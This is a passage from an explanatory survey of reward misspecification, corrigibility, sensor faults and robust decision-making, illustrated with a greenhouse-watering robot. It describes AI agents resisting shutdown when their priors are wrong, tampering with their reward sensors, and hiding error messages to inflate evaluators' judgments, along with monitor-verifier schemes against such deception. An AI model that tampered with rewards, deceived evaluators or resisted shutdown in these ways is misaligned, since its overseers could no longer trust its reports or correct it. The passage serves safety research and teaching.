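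The form of the limit makes a large difference. Cross and colleagues point to quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top share of options instead of taking the best one. In the invented case, an agent that picked from the top 10% by proxy reward would use the loophole 1% of the time and average 0.93. This works well because there is only one loophole, and if a tenth of the policies were loopholes, the same rule would pick one every time.

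### Reading the reward in context

A designer can also change how the agent interprets the proxy. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, rather than as its definition. Singh, Lewis and Barto had observed in 2010 that the best reward to give a limited agent may differ from what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* instead addresses the designer's limitations, which the agent has to allow for.

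The main idea is that designers write rewards with particular situations in mind. They try out the agent in a training environment and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right. The reward is therefore good evidence about what they want in that environment and poor evidence about anything that never came up there. The method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. If w* is the true set of weights, w̃ is the set that the designer wrote and M̃ is the training environment, the likelihood is

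P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w* · φ(ξ)])

In this formula, ξ is the path that the agent would take in M̃ if it optimised w̃, φ(ξ) counts the features along that path, and E is the average over such paths. A designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour in training that scores well on their true reward. β measures how reliable the designer is. When β is zero, they write rewards at random, and as it grows they come closer to always choosing the best one. The agent then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying this likelihood by its prior over the true weights.

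Suppose the greenhouse designer wrote "a dry bed costs 2" after trying the robot only on a bed where θ was 0.2. The robot initially assigns equal probability to true costs of 1, 2, 3 and 8, and assumes that the designer could have written any of these. On the training bed, a written cost of 1, 2 or 3 makes the robot wait, and a cost of 8 makes it water. If β is 10, the robot concludes that 1, 2 and 3 each have a probability of about 0.33 and that 8 has a probability of about 0.002. The robot has nearly ruled out 8 but has learned almost nothing about which of the other three is correct, because they all lead to the same action on the training bed.

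The calculation is much harder for realistic tasks, because to turn the likelihood into a probability the agent has to consider every reward the designer might have written and solve a planning problem for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first uses a random sample of possible rewards. In the second, the agent works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times.

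### From uncertainty to caution

Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself make an agent cautious. If the greenhouse robot averages over its beliefs, it estimates the penalty for a dry bed at about 2, and at θ = 0.45 it waits, as it would if it took the designer literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent draw a sample of possible rewards from its beliefs and choose the plan that does best under the worst of them. If the penalty for a dry bed might be 3, waiting could lose 1.35 on average, so the robot waters.

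A worst-case rule needs a reference point, because only differences between rewards matter. In the greenhouse, watering reduces the reward by 1 whatever the designer thinks of dry beds, so it is a natural safe choice. In other tasks the zero point is arbitrary, and moving it can change which action looks safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results by comparing each plan with the agent's typical behaviour in training.

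They tested the method in a simulated world called Lavaland, in which a robot crosses a grid to reach a target. The designer wants it to arrive quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass and contain no lava, so the designer never thinks to mention it. The test maps are 5% lava. The researchers measured how often the robot entered a lava square in four versions of the task:

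- The robot has a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava, but the training maps give the designer no way to check the weight on lava.
- The robot has two sensors that always agree in training. In the test, lava looks like the target to one and like grass to the other.
- The robot sees 50 numbers for each square instead of a terrain type. The designer fits a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares.
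- The robot sees the same 50 numbers, but the designer first trains a classifier to recognise the three familiar types, and bases the reward on its output.

A robot that took the proxy literally often went into the lava, while robots that used inverse reward design avoided it more reliably. In the second version, for example, they headed for the squares that both sensors recognised as the target. The fourth version was the hardest for every method because the classifier had to label each lava square as dirt, grass or target, and on a map with several lava squares, it was fairly likely to label at least one as the target.

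These results show that the inference can work when its assumptions hold, but the experiment had no human designers. The researchers drew the proxy at random in the first two versions and fixed the values themselves in the others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say they would need studies with people and more realistic models of designers' mistakes.

The caution also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. If a dry bed were really a loss of only 1 for the greenhouse designer, the cautious robot would water every morning at a loss of 1, when waiting would have meant a loss of 0.45.

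The robot also now depends on new assumptions about the designer. The true reward has to be in the robot's hypothesis space, or close to something that is, and the robot has to know which situations the designer had in mind. Suppose the designer had actually tried the robot on a bed where θ was 0.4. A written cost of 3 would have made the robot water that bed, so the designer's choice of 2 would be strong evidence against 3. A robot that wrongly believed θ was 0.2 in training would miss this evidence.

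### Learning the goal from a person

Inverse reward design helps the agent interpret the information it already has but doesn't give it more. An agent can get more by asking people questions or watching what they do. Marklund and colleagues suggest this as a way to avoid the limit in their theorem, which applies only to goals that designers fix in advance. In the simplified case with 1,000 groups of outcomes, most of the 2,300 bits concern groups that turn out to be unattainable. An agent that first found out which group was attainable would need guidance only about that group. If 1% of outcomes are safe, a designer who could recognise a safe outcome could identify one in about seven bits.

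Assistance games are the best-known model of such learning. Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan introduced them in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a prior over possible rewards and learns from what the person does. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists uncertainty about the reward as one of three ways to stop an agent from resisting shutdown. The others are to make the agent indifferent to being switched off and to make it act as if that will never happen.

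The greenhouse shows why uncertainty can make a robot accept correction. Suppose the robot knows that θ is 0.45 and thinks a dry bed is equally likely to mean a loss of 1 or 3 for the designer. Waiting has an average loss of 0.9, compared with 1 for watering, so the robot plans to wait. Now suppose the designer, who knows the true loss from a dry bed, can order the robot to water. If that loss is 3, they will give the order, for a loss of 1. If it is 1, they will let the robot wait, for an average loss of 0.45. The robot's expected loss if it obeys is therefore 0.725, which is lower than 0.9, so it has a reason of its own to leave the designer in charge. A robot that was certain a dry bed meant a loss of 2 would see the order as a mistake, because watering would raise its expected loss from 0.9 to 1.

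The argument depends on the designer being fairly reliable. If the designer gave the wrong instruction with probability e, the average loss from obeying would be 0.725 + 0.45e. The uncertain robot should therefore obey only if the designer is wrong less than about 39% of the time. A robot that has learned more about the goal has less to gain from obeying, so it should obey only if the designer is wrong even less often.

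In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analyze the case where the robot's model is correct. A person gives an order in each round, and the robot uses all the orders so far to estimate the person's preferences before deciding whether to comply. They prove that a robot that uses this evidence as well as possible never does worse on average than one that obeys every order. The two behave identically if the person always gives the best order, but when the person makes mistakes, the first robot does better by sometimes disobeying. If its estimates become accurate, it ends up following orders only when they are right.

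Even a correct model doesn't guarantee that the robot will learn the goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a limit on what a robot can infer when the same action is best for more than one goal. Suppose two goals are equally likely, and one action is the only best one under the true goal but ties with a second action under the other goal. A perfectly rational person who breaks ties at random takes the shared action every time under the true goal and half the time under the other. Seeing it therefore raises the probability of the true goal only from 1/2 to 2/3. If both goals had the same best actions, the robot would learn nothing. For example, a robot that watches its designer at a bed where θ is 0.2 can't tell whether a dry bed has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, because the designer would leave the bed alone in all three cases.

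### When the robot is wrong about the person

A prior over goals can exclude the true goal, just as a prior over θ can exclude the true θ. Suppose the greenhouse robot considers only costs of 1 and 2, but the true cost is 3. Waiting looks better than watering under both candidates, so when the designer orders the robot to water, it can only conclude that the designer has made a mistake. Even if the designer repeats the order every morning, the robot will keep waiting, at an extra cost of 0.35 each time.

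Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that such errors remove a robot's incentive to obey just when people most need it to obey. In the first example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on a fact that only the person knows. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. Half of these robots, or 5% of the total, lose 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases earn at most 2 each, so the average is negative and the person would be better off without the robot.

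Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot thinks that carrying on is better whatever the person knows. Carey then considers several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Program the robot to obey the shutdown instruction automatically | Works, with an average value of 0.9, unless the robot can avoid situations where the instruction is available |
| Give the robot a large reward for shutting down | The robot also shuts down when nothing is wrong, so it achieves nothing |
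| Pay the robot whatever it would have expected to earn by carrying on | Works if avoiding the shutdown instruction costs the robot slightly; fails if it gains slightly |

Carey chose the payoffs to make the point, so they are not evidence of how often a real system would behave like this. The examples use a wrong reward formula, but Carey says that a wrong prior would cause the same problems "with trivial modification". The greenhouse robot that excludes the true cost is one such case. The theorems that guarantee a benefit from disobedience assume that the robot's beliefs about the goal are correct. Carey concludes that designers should want a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, carefully checked piece of code rather than on an entire prior and reward model being right.

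Milli and colleagues tested milder errors in simulation. The person's preferences depended on ten features of each action, and the robot's model had either too few features or too many. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the right model, and it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model was missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and it could do worse than one that always obeyed.

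A robot with missing features can't make sense of some orders. Suppose the designer tells it not to water because the roots are waterlogged, but its model contains only dry soil and the cost of watering. It will infer that dry soil matters less than it thought. In other cases, no preferences in its model would justify the order, so it treats the order as an error. Milli and colleagues suggest treating such orders as a warning sign that features are missing. With one common method of estimation, a robot with the right features should nearly always agree with the first order it receives. The robot can therefore obey at first while it checks how often it would have agreed with each order taken alone. If the rate is too low, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, a robot that did this for ten orders performed better with missing features and no worse with the right ones.

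A robot's errors about how carefully people choose had less effect. Milli and colleagues model a person who usually gives good orders but makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. With the same approximate method of estimation, a robot that misjudges how error-prone the person is will still take the same actions, because the mistake only rescales its estimates. A fully Bayesian robot, though optimal in theory, doesn't have this protection, because it also weighs the orders against its prior.

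The effects of other errors about people are harder to avoid. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the standard models of how people's behaviour depends on their preferences. They found that with any of these models, a robot could infer the wrong reward if it assumed the wrong discount rate or the wrong dynamics.

Suppose a grower values next week's income at only half of today's, so she sells her tomatoes today for 10 rather than keep them for a week, when they would be worth 15 to her. A robot that assumes she discounts by just 10% a week will infer that next week's tomatoes are worth at most about 11 to her. If it later has to choose between those tomatoes and another crop worth 12, both available on the same day, it will wrongly pick the other crop.

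For an example of wrong dynamics, suppose a dry bed costs the greenhouse designer 2, as in the original example, but they believe that θ is 0.6. They water by hand every morning because they expect waiting to cost 1.2. A robot that knows θ is 0.45, and assumes the designer knows it too, can explain the watering only if a dry bed costs the designer more than 2.2. The robot therefore mistakes the designer's false belief for a strong preference and waters as well, even though waiting would better satisfy the designer's real preferences.

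False beliefs can also lead a person to write the wrong reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, study rewards that go wrong because the person's expectations don't match what the robot will do. In an invented case in the greenhouse, the designer wants a lamp on and believes that the left switch controls it. The right switch actually controls it, and turning on both blows a fuse. The designer can reward only the positions of the switches. A reward that favours the left switch works in the greenhouse the designer imagines but fails in the real one, and the reverse is true of a reward that favours the right switch.

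Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the robot use the reward to infer what the person expects to happen, and then look for behaviour that meets those expectations in the real environment, asking the person where necessary. In the greenhouse, the robot would see a reward for the left switch, work out that the designer expected light, and turn on the right switch instead. To do this, it needs to know what the designer believes about the switches. If it assumed the designer understood the wiring, it would conclude that the designer wanted the lamp off.

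## When the sensors are misdescribed

In the examples so far, the greenhouse robot's moisture sensor has always been right. Real sensors make mistakes, and the observation model can misdescribe a sensor in three ways. It can get the amount of noise wrong, rule out a fault that the sensor has, or leave out the robot's own influence on the reading.

Suppose a hot week has raised θ to 0.6, and the robot knows this. It now also reads its sensor, a soil probe, before deciding whether to water. Without the probe, it should water every morning for a loss of 1, because waiting would lose 1.2 on average.

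### Noise of the wrong size

The designer believes the probe is right 95% of the time, whether the soil is dry or moist. The robot therefore waters when the reading is dry and waits when it is wet. If the probe is right only 80% of the time, the robot puts the probability of dry soil after a wet reading at 0.07, when it should be 0.27. Both numbers are below 0.5, so waiting is still the right choice. The robot loses more than it would with a better probe, but correcting its observation model wouldn't reduce the loss.

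| Condition of the probe | Average loss if the robot follows it |
| --- | --- |
| Right 95% of the time | 0.65 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.80 |
| Right 70% of the time | 0.90 |
| Right 60% of the time | 1.00 |
| Stuck at "wet" | 1.20 |

Below 60%, the robot would do better to ignore the probe and water every morning.

Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, ask how far an observation model can be from the truth before a given policy's value falls below the designer's threshold. If the greenhouse designer could accept an average loss of 0.9, both error rates could rise from 5% to 30%. Allowing more error never improves the worst case, so an algorithm can find the limit by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. The error can depend only on the agent's state and action, or it can also vary with the agent's history.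 The algorithms handle models with tens of thousands of states. To use the results, someone still has to find out how much error the sensor actually has.

*Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2025) bounds the loss when a controller uses the wrong model both to plan and to update its beliefs. The bounds depend on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same set of outcomes. Under certain conditions, a small distance guarantees a small loss. If a probe is assumed to be right 95% of the time but is right only 80% of the time, the distance is 0.15. If the probe is stuck, the distance is 0.95, close to the maximum of 1, so the bound guarantees very little.

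Small errors can still matter when an agent gathers evidence about something permanent, as with the worker in Jin's example. Jin also describes a 2020 result by Frick, Iijima and Ishii that when people learn from each other's actions, arbitrarily small mistakes about what kinds of people are in the group can make everyone certain of something false. The actions serve as sensor readings, but they depend on the truth only through other people's beliefs.

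### A fault that the model excludes

Now suppose the probe is stuck at "wet", while the robot still assumes that it is right 95% of the time and that its errors are independent. After one reading, the robot calculates the probability of dry soil as

0.6 × 0.05 ÷ (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.07

If the robot takes ten readings to be safe, each one divides its odds of dry soil by 19, and its estimate of the probability falls to about 2 in 10 trillion. But a stuck probe gives the same reading whatever the soil is like, so the readings carry no information and the true probability is still 0.6. The robot waits every morning and loses 0.2 more on average than it would without a probe.

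Most of this false certainty comes from the assumption of independence. If the robot had assumed that all ten readings were right or wrong together, they would have counted as one, and the probability would have stayed at 0.07. That would also have been wrong, and the robot would still have waited. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which proposes a belief-tracking component for language-model agents, acknowledges that "none of the guarantees survive" when the model is misspecified. It adds that classical planners fail in the same way.

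The designer can instead include the fault in the robot's hypothesis space. Suppose the designer assigns a prior probability of 1% to a permanently stuck probe, and the robot takes ten readings every morning. A working probe gives ten wet readings on only about 24% of mornings, because the soil has to be moist and all ten readings have to be right. A stuck probe gives ten wet readings every morning, so each morning with that result multiplies the odds of a stuck probe by about 4.2. After the fourth morning's readings, the probability is 75% for a stuck probe and 45% for dry soil, so the robot still waits. On the fifth morning, these probabilities rise to 93% and 56%, and it starts watering.

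Whether the prior is zero matters much more than its exact value. The robot would start watering on the eleventh morning if its prior were one in a million, but it would never start if its prior were zero.

*Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) applies the same kind of remedy to computer models that run alongside a physical system. An agent that treats a classifier's labels as true may do nothing when the system enters a noisy-sensor condition. The proposed agent tracks the probability of each of four conditions and uses those probabilities to choose its corrections.

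The greenhouse robot could identify the fault quickly because it knew that the week was hot. If it thought θ was equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, a run of wet readings could also mean a damp week, and after five mornings it would put the probability of a stuck probe at only 44%. Even if it became certain of the fault, it would have no evidence about θ, so it would go back to 0.4 as the probability of dry soil and keep waiting. Designers also can't list faults they haven't thought of, though a general test of model fit might flag the fifty wet readings without identifying the fault.

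### Reward as a sensor reading

Many agents learn how well they are doing from a signal, such as a score from a program or a button that a person presses. Like any other reading, this signal can be wrong even if the designer's idea of success is right. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. Averaging the reward over many visits to the shower won't correct the error, because it is the same every time.

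In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. They prove that if the agent can't rule out any reward function or any corruption function, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs every world with one in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. Since the agent can't tell the two worlds apart, it behaves the same in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. The house robot may suspect that the reward for showering is false, but without further assumptions it has just as much reason to suspect the reward for baking cakes.

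Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, most states have fairly high rewards, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. They consider an agent that treats the observed reward as evidence about the true one, much as inverse reward design treats a written reward. Its worst-case regret can still be as high as 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. After visiting every state, the agent settles on the one it thinks best, but the observed rewards are also consistent with that state being corrupt and almost worthless. An agent with accurate beliefs about where corruption is likely could still do well on average.

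More of the same data wouldn't help, because an ordinary learning agent sees a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the observed reward is too high, no other observation reveals the error. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it also gets reports about each state from elsewhere. It needs a report from at least one place that it knows to be safe, or reports from more than 2q places if at most q of them could be corrupt, so that most of the reports are right. By the same reasoning, ten readings from one probe in the greenhouse count as one report. If at most one probe can be faulty and the others are always right, three probes are enough.

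| Source of evidence | Where the agent can get it | Enough to correct the reward? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward signal | Only in the state that it describes | Only if nothing is corrupt |
| A person's actions | In states near the one that they concern | Often not |
| Stories about what people value | In many states, about almost any state | Plausibly |
| Careful human evaluations | In a safe place, such as the laboratory | Plausibly |

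The last column holds only if the fault comes from the place where the agent receives the report. If the stories or the evaluators share a bias, a majority vote will reproduce it.

Without extra data, an agent can limit the damage by choosing at random among states with high observed rewards, as a quantilizer does. Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid with one corrupt square, whose observed reward was 1 and true reward was 0, and one, two or four good squares worth 0.9 each. A standard learning agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square. Its average observed reward was about 0.92, but its average true reward was never above 0.04. The best quantilizer's average true reward was 0.38 with one good square, 0.62 with two and 0.77 with four. Results varied a lot between runs. With one good square, they also ranged from 0.05 to 0.38 depending on which of three thresholds was used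 for a high reward. By the paper's definition, all three thresholds select the same squares, so those differences probably come from details of the implementation.

### Goals about the world and goals about readings

The house robot came across its false reward by accident, but a more capable agent could produce one deliberately. *Environmental goals*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an agent that should put an apricot on a plate. A person watches and presses a reward button on seeing the apricot. The agent could use a real apricot, make a fake one, take over the button, change how a press registers, or take over the reward channel. All of these produce the same reading. The designer intended a real apricot to be the only way to produce that reading, but whether it is depends on what else the agent can do.

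Suppose the greenhouse designer scores the robot by its probe, with a loss of 2 whenever the reading is dry. The probe now works perfectly, but the robot can pour a cup of water over it before the reading, at a loss of 0.1. In the hot week, a robot that does this every morning and never waters the bed has a measured loss of 0.1, while the designer's loss is 1.3. A more accurate probe wouldn't help, because the soil around it really is wet.

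The robot could wet the probe even with a correct observation model. In a POMDP, the probability of a reading can depend on the action, so a correct model would include the effect of the cup. If the reward depends on the reading, the robot can use this model to predict that wetting the probe will raise its reward. It would have no reason to wet the probe if the reward depended on the state of the bed, since doing so would only make the reading uninformative.

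*What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, a 2019 forum post, argues that a reward based on camera images can still be flawed even if the agent can't tamper with it and an ideal judge grades every image. Many states of the world produce the same image, so the judge can't tell whether an entirely black one is good or bad. In an example from the discussion, a designer wants an agent to gather blue blocks and rewards it for seeing blue. This might work if the agent can only move blocks, but not if it also has blue paint. Whether the reward is safe therefore depends on the environment too. The post limits its claim to rewards based on one observation or a few recent ones, and exempts methods in which people judge whole sequences.

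A reply to the post suggests defining the reward over the agent's own model of the world, which requires the designer to identify the right part of that model. Arbital's article describes this as pointing the agent at a hidden cause of its sense data, and suggests identifying the cause early, while the agent is too limited to interfere. Another approach is to give the agent new ways to cheat during training, with an extra signal that marks each one as cheating, and later switch that signal off. The agent would have to keep pursuing real apricots as its abilities grew, even once it could interfere with the extra signal. Yudkowsky comments in the article that this approach is easier to try, but may teach the agent only to avoid its own interference and not to care about apricots. The article proposes a toy problem for comparing such methods and notes that nobody had tested it.

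### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People whose judgments train an agent also act as its sensors. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) recall a 2017 experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be holding it, so the evaluators approved. Lang and Forré also cite 2024 work in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise about the quality of answers and programs.

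Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse such cases mathematically. The agent sees everything, but the evaluator sees only some observations and forms a belief about what happened. The evaluator's judgment then tends to follow

apparent value = Σ P(what happened | what the evaluator saw) × value of what happened

where the probabilities are the evaluator's own and the sum runs over everything that might have happened. Standard training treats the judgment as if it were about what really happened, so it favours behaviour with a high apparent value.

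In one example, an agent installs software and can suppress the error messages. If the user sees no message, the installation either failed silently or never took place. Suppose, using invented numbers, that installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure with visible error messages −3, a hidden failure −4, and no attempt 0. A user who sees no message thinks a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely.

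| Behaviour | True average value | Apparent average value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Install and show any errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Install and hide any errors | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Don't try | 0 | −2.0 |

Training on this user's judgments would teach the agent to hide errors. Installing without hiding errors would look better to the user only if, when they saw no message, they thought there was more than a 75% chance that a failure had been hidden.

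Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for when an agent makes the evaluator overestimate its work by more than the truly best behaviour would, and so appears better. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive. The opposite problem, which they call "overjustification", occurs when an agent reduces the evaluator's underestimate but does worse work as a result. For example, if a successful installation normally leaves no message and the user tends to assume that nothing happened, the agent may learn to produce long logs that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues prove that if training selects a policy that isn't truly best, and no truly best policy looks as good, then the selected policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

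An obvious correction is to interpret the feedback in light of the evaluator's limited view. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. In three of four test cases where standard training chose the wrong action, the corrected method chose the right one, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. Some uncertainty can remain no matter how much feedback there is. In the installation example, a success looks the same to the user whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the agent can't learn from feedback how much the user would mind the suppression.

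Nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré propose modelling beliefs about a smaller set of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. If the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, the system should credit the approval to grasping, not to hovering in front of the ball. They prove that the feedback is enough to identify the person's values if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. For example, if someone evaluating the greenhouse robot always believed it had used the same amount of water, their judgments would contain no information about how much they cared about waste. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to represent people's beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

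Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that methods based on evaluators' beliefs don't carry over to open-ended language tasks. They add a monitor, which sees the agent's full record and is rewarded for exposing deception, and a verifier, which checks the monitor's claims. The agent is penalized for each confirmed deception. They prove that the agent is honest in every equilibrium if the verifier is perfect and the expected penalty for any deceptive policy exceeds what the agent gains from misjudgment. In the installation example, hiding errors raises the apparent value 1.0 above the true value, and the agent hides a failure half the time, so a penalty above 2 for each hidden failure would meet the condition, though any penalty above 1 would make hiding unprofitable. The result also holds with an imperfect verifier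 if its errors are small enough and the penalties meet a stricter condition.

In experiments on three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the best alternative. It also improved success without deception by 15.3% on a search task and 39.8% on a shopping task. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. However, the theory assumes the monitor has the true record of what the agent did. If the agent can alter that record, or if the record omits some effects of its actions, the monitor has only a partial view too.

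## Asking for robustness instead of a precise model

A robot can't discover a sensor fault if its designer gave that fault zero probability, but it can be hard to say what the probability should be. The designer can avoid the choice by giving the agent a set of models, without assigning probabilities to them, and a rule for handling the set. In *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, Van Oosten and Wang (2026) follow the economist Frank Knight in distinguishing risk, where people know the probabilities, from ambiguity, where they can't settle on a single probability model.

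Suppose the hot week is over, θ is back at 0.45, and the robot again decides before it gets a reading. The designer says only that θ is between 0.2 and 0.6.

### Two rules that disagree

Under the worst-case rule, the robot judges each policy by its result in the least favourable model in the set. If V(π, θ) is the expected reward of policy π when the unknown value is θ, the robot looks for the policy that achieves

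max over π of [min over θ of V(π, θ)]

Under minimax regret, it compares each policy with the best that any policy could have achieved for the same θ, written V*(θ), and makes the largest shortfall as small as possible:

min over π of [max over θ of (V*(θ) − V(π, θ))]

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) traces the worst-case rule to Wald and minimax regret to Savage. The two rules lead to different choices in the greenhouse.

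| Action | Loss if θ = 0.2 | Loss if θ = 0.6 | Worst loss | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The worst-case robot waters because waiting could lose 1.2, while the minimax-regret robot waits because waiting can lose at most 0.2 more than the better choice. With θ at 0.45, waiting is right. If θ were 0.58, waiting would lose 1.16 on average, and the minimax-regret robot would be wrong to wait.

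The robot's decision can depend on the range the designer chooses. In this example, the minimax-regret robot waits whenever the midpoint of the range is below 0.5. If a cautious designer raised the top of the range to 0.9, the midpoint would rise to 0.55 and the robot would water, even though nothing in the greenhouse had changed.

Robust Markov decision processes apply the worst-case rule to a series of decisions. For each state and action, the designer supplies a set of possible transition probabilities, and the agent plans for the least favourable ones. Using a separate set at each step makes planning easier but can exaggerate the danger. Suppose the designer knows that the soil dries with probability 0.6 on half the nights and 0.2 on the others, in an unknown order. Waiting every morning would lose 0.8 on average. But if each night has its own range from 0.2 to 0.6 in the model, the robot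 plans for 0.6 every night and so it waters.

The worst-case approach also doesn't by itself determine how the set should change with new information, as Van Oosten and Wang point out. If the set never changed, the worst-case robot would still be watering after 100 nights, 45 of them dry. Van Oosten and Wang therefore derive the set from a prior. The set is wider for a decision-maker who is more averse to ambiguity, and it shrinks as the data concentrate the agent's beliefs. The agent can then learn, but errors in the prior again affect what it learns. With a prior that allowed only 0.2 and 0.6, the set would shrink towards 0.6.

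### A Bayesian designer and a non-Bayesian agent

The worst-case robot behaves just like a Bayesian robot that is certain θ is 0.6. Dennis argues, however, that replacing a robust rule with a suitable prior can be impractical, and that a designer who reasons by Bayes' rule may do best to build an agent that doesn't reason that way.

In his chess example, the designer of a Bayesian player has to write down beliefs about how the opponent will play. Any opponent model simple enough to write down will play imperfectly, so an agent that plans against it doesn't have to play perfect chess. The designer can instead tell the agent, in one sentence, to prepare for the worst possible opponent, and a policy that does well against that opponent will do well against anyone.

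In games like chess, a good enough prior would in principle do as well as asking for robustness, because the best policy against the worst case is also a best response to some belief about the opponent. But that belief has to describe a perfect player, and nobody can write it down without having more or less solved chess. Dennis's point is about how much the designer has to write, so the existence of a suitable prior doesn't refute it.

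Even with the right prior, a Bayesian robot may not act robustly. If the greenhouse robot can choose at random, it achieves the smallest possible maximum regret, 0.15, by watering on a quarter of mornings. The matching prior puts probability 0.25 on θ = 0.2 and 0.75 on θ = 0.6, which makes the chance of dry soil 0.5. A Bayesian robot with this prior is indifferent between watering and waiting, so it might water every morning and risk a regret of 0.6.

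Chess suits Dennis's argument because a policy that prepares for the strongest opponent gives up little against the others. Even there, the policy guarantees only the result that a perfect opponent would allow, which may be a draw, so it might miss chances to beat a beginner. In the greenhouse, preparing for the worst means watering when the robot should wait. Dennis presents the chess case informally and doesn't prove that no short prior would work.

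### Claims about the agent's own policy

Dennis and colleagues show that, with finitely many policies, almost any sensible ranking of them is equivalent to ranking them by average performance, provided that the probabilities of the environments can depend on the policy. The main condition is that the ranking never prefers a policy whose best result is worse than another's worst. This result covers both ordinary priors, which use the same probabilities for every policy, and the worst-case rule, which puts all the probability on whichever environment is worst for the policy being ranked.

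Dennis therefore interprets the worst-case rule as the claim that "the world is one of the worst for your policy", and calls such claims self-referential. People often make them in conversation. You can quickly tell a friend "You will not make money on the stock market", but explaining why each of their schemes would fail could take a very long time. A standard Bayesian agent can reach this conclusion only through its beliefs about the market, so a designer who already knows it has no direct way to give it to the agent.

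In Dennis's example, an agent's car has broken down and there is time for one repair. A working engine is worth 25 and a mechanic costs 5, so the agent should try to fix the engine itself only if it is at least 80% sure of success. The engine has one of six faults. The agent is 90% sure that there is water in the fuel. If told that there isn't, it becomes 90% sure of a blocked air intake, and so on. The designer would have to rule out four faults, one at a time, before the agent paid the mechanic. The designer could instead tell the agent that no repair it attempts has more than a 50% chance of working. The agent would then pay the mechanic, because that is worth 20 and attempting a repair itself is worth at most 12.5.

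A self-referential claim can be read in two ways because it doesn't specify what would happen if the agent acted differently. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The designer tells the agent that the other player will make the same choice as the agent.

- On the agent-referential reading, the claim would hold whatever the agent chose. Cooperating would earn 2 and defecting 1, so the agent cooperates.
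- On the strategy-referential reading, the claim covers only the choice that the agent actually makes. The other player's move stays fixed while the agent considers its options, and defecting always earns 1 more, so the agent defects.

The strategy-referential reading is circular because the agent's choice depends on the claim, whose meaning depends on that choice. Dennis proves that a consistent belief still exists under mild conditions. He also proves that the agent-referential reading leads to a choice that the strategy-referential reading also allows, unless the claim makes an otherwise inferior choice look better, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. For many practical purposes, a designer can therefore use such claims without deciding which reading is right.

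These claims can still be false. An agent wrongly told that it can't fix engines will pay a mechanic to fix a trivial fault. Dennis also acknowledges that someone still has to build systems that act effectively on these claims.

### Training on environments with high regret

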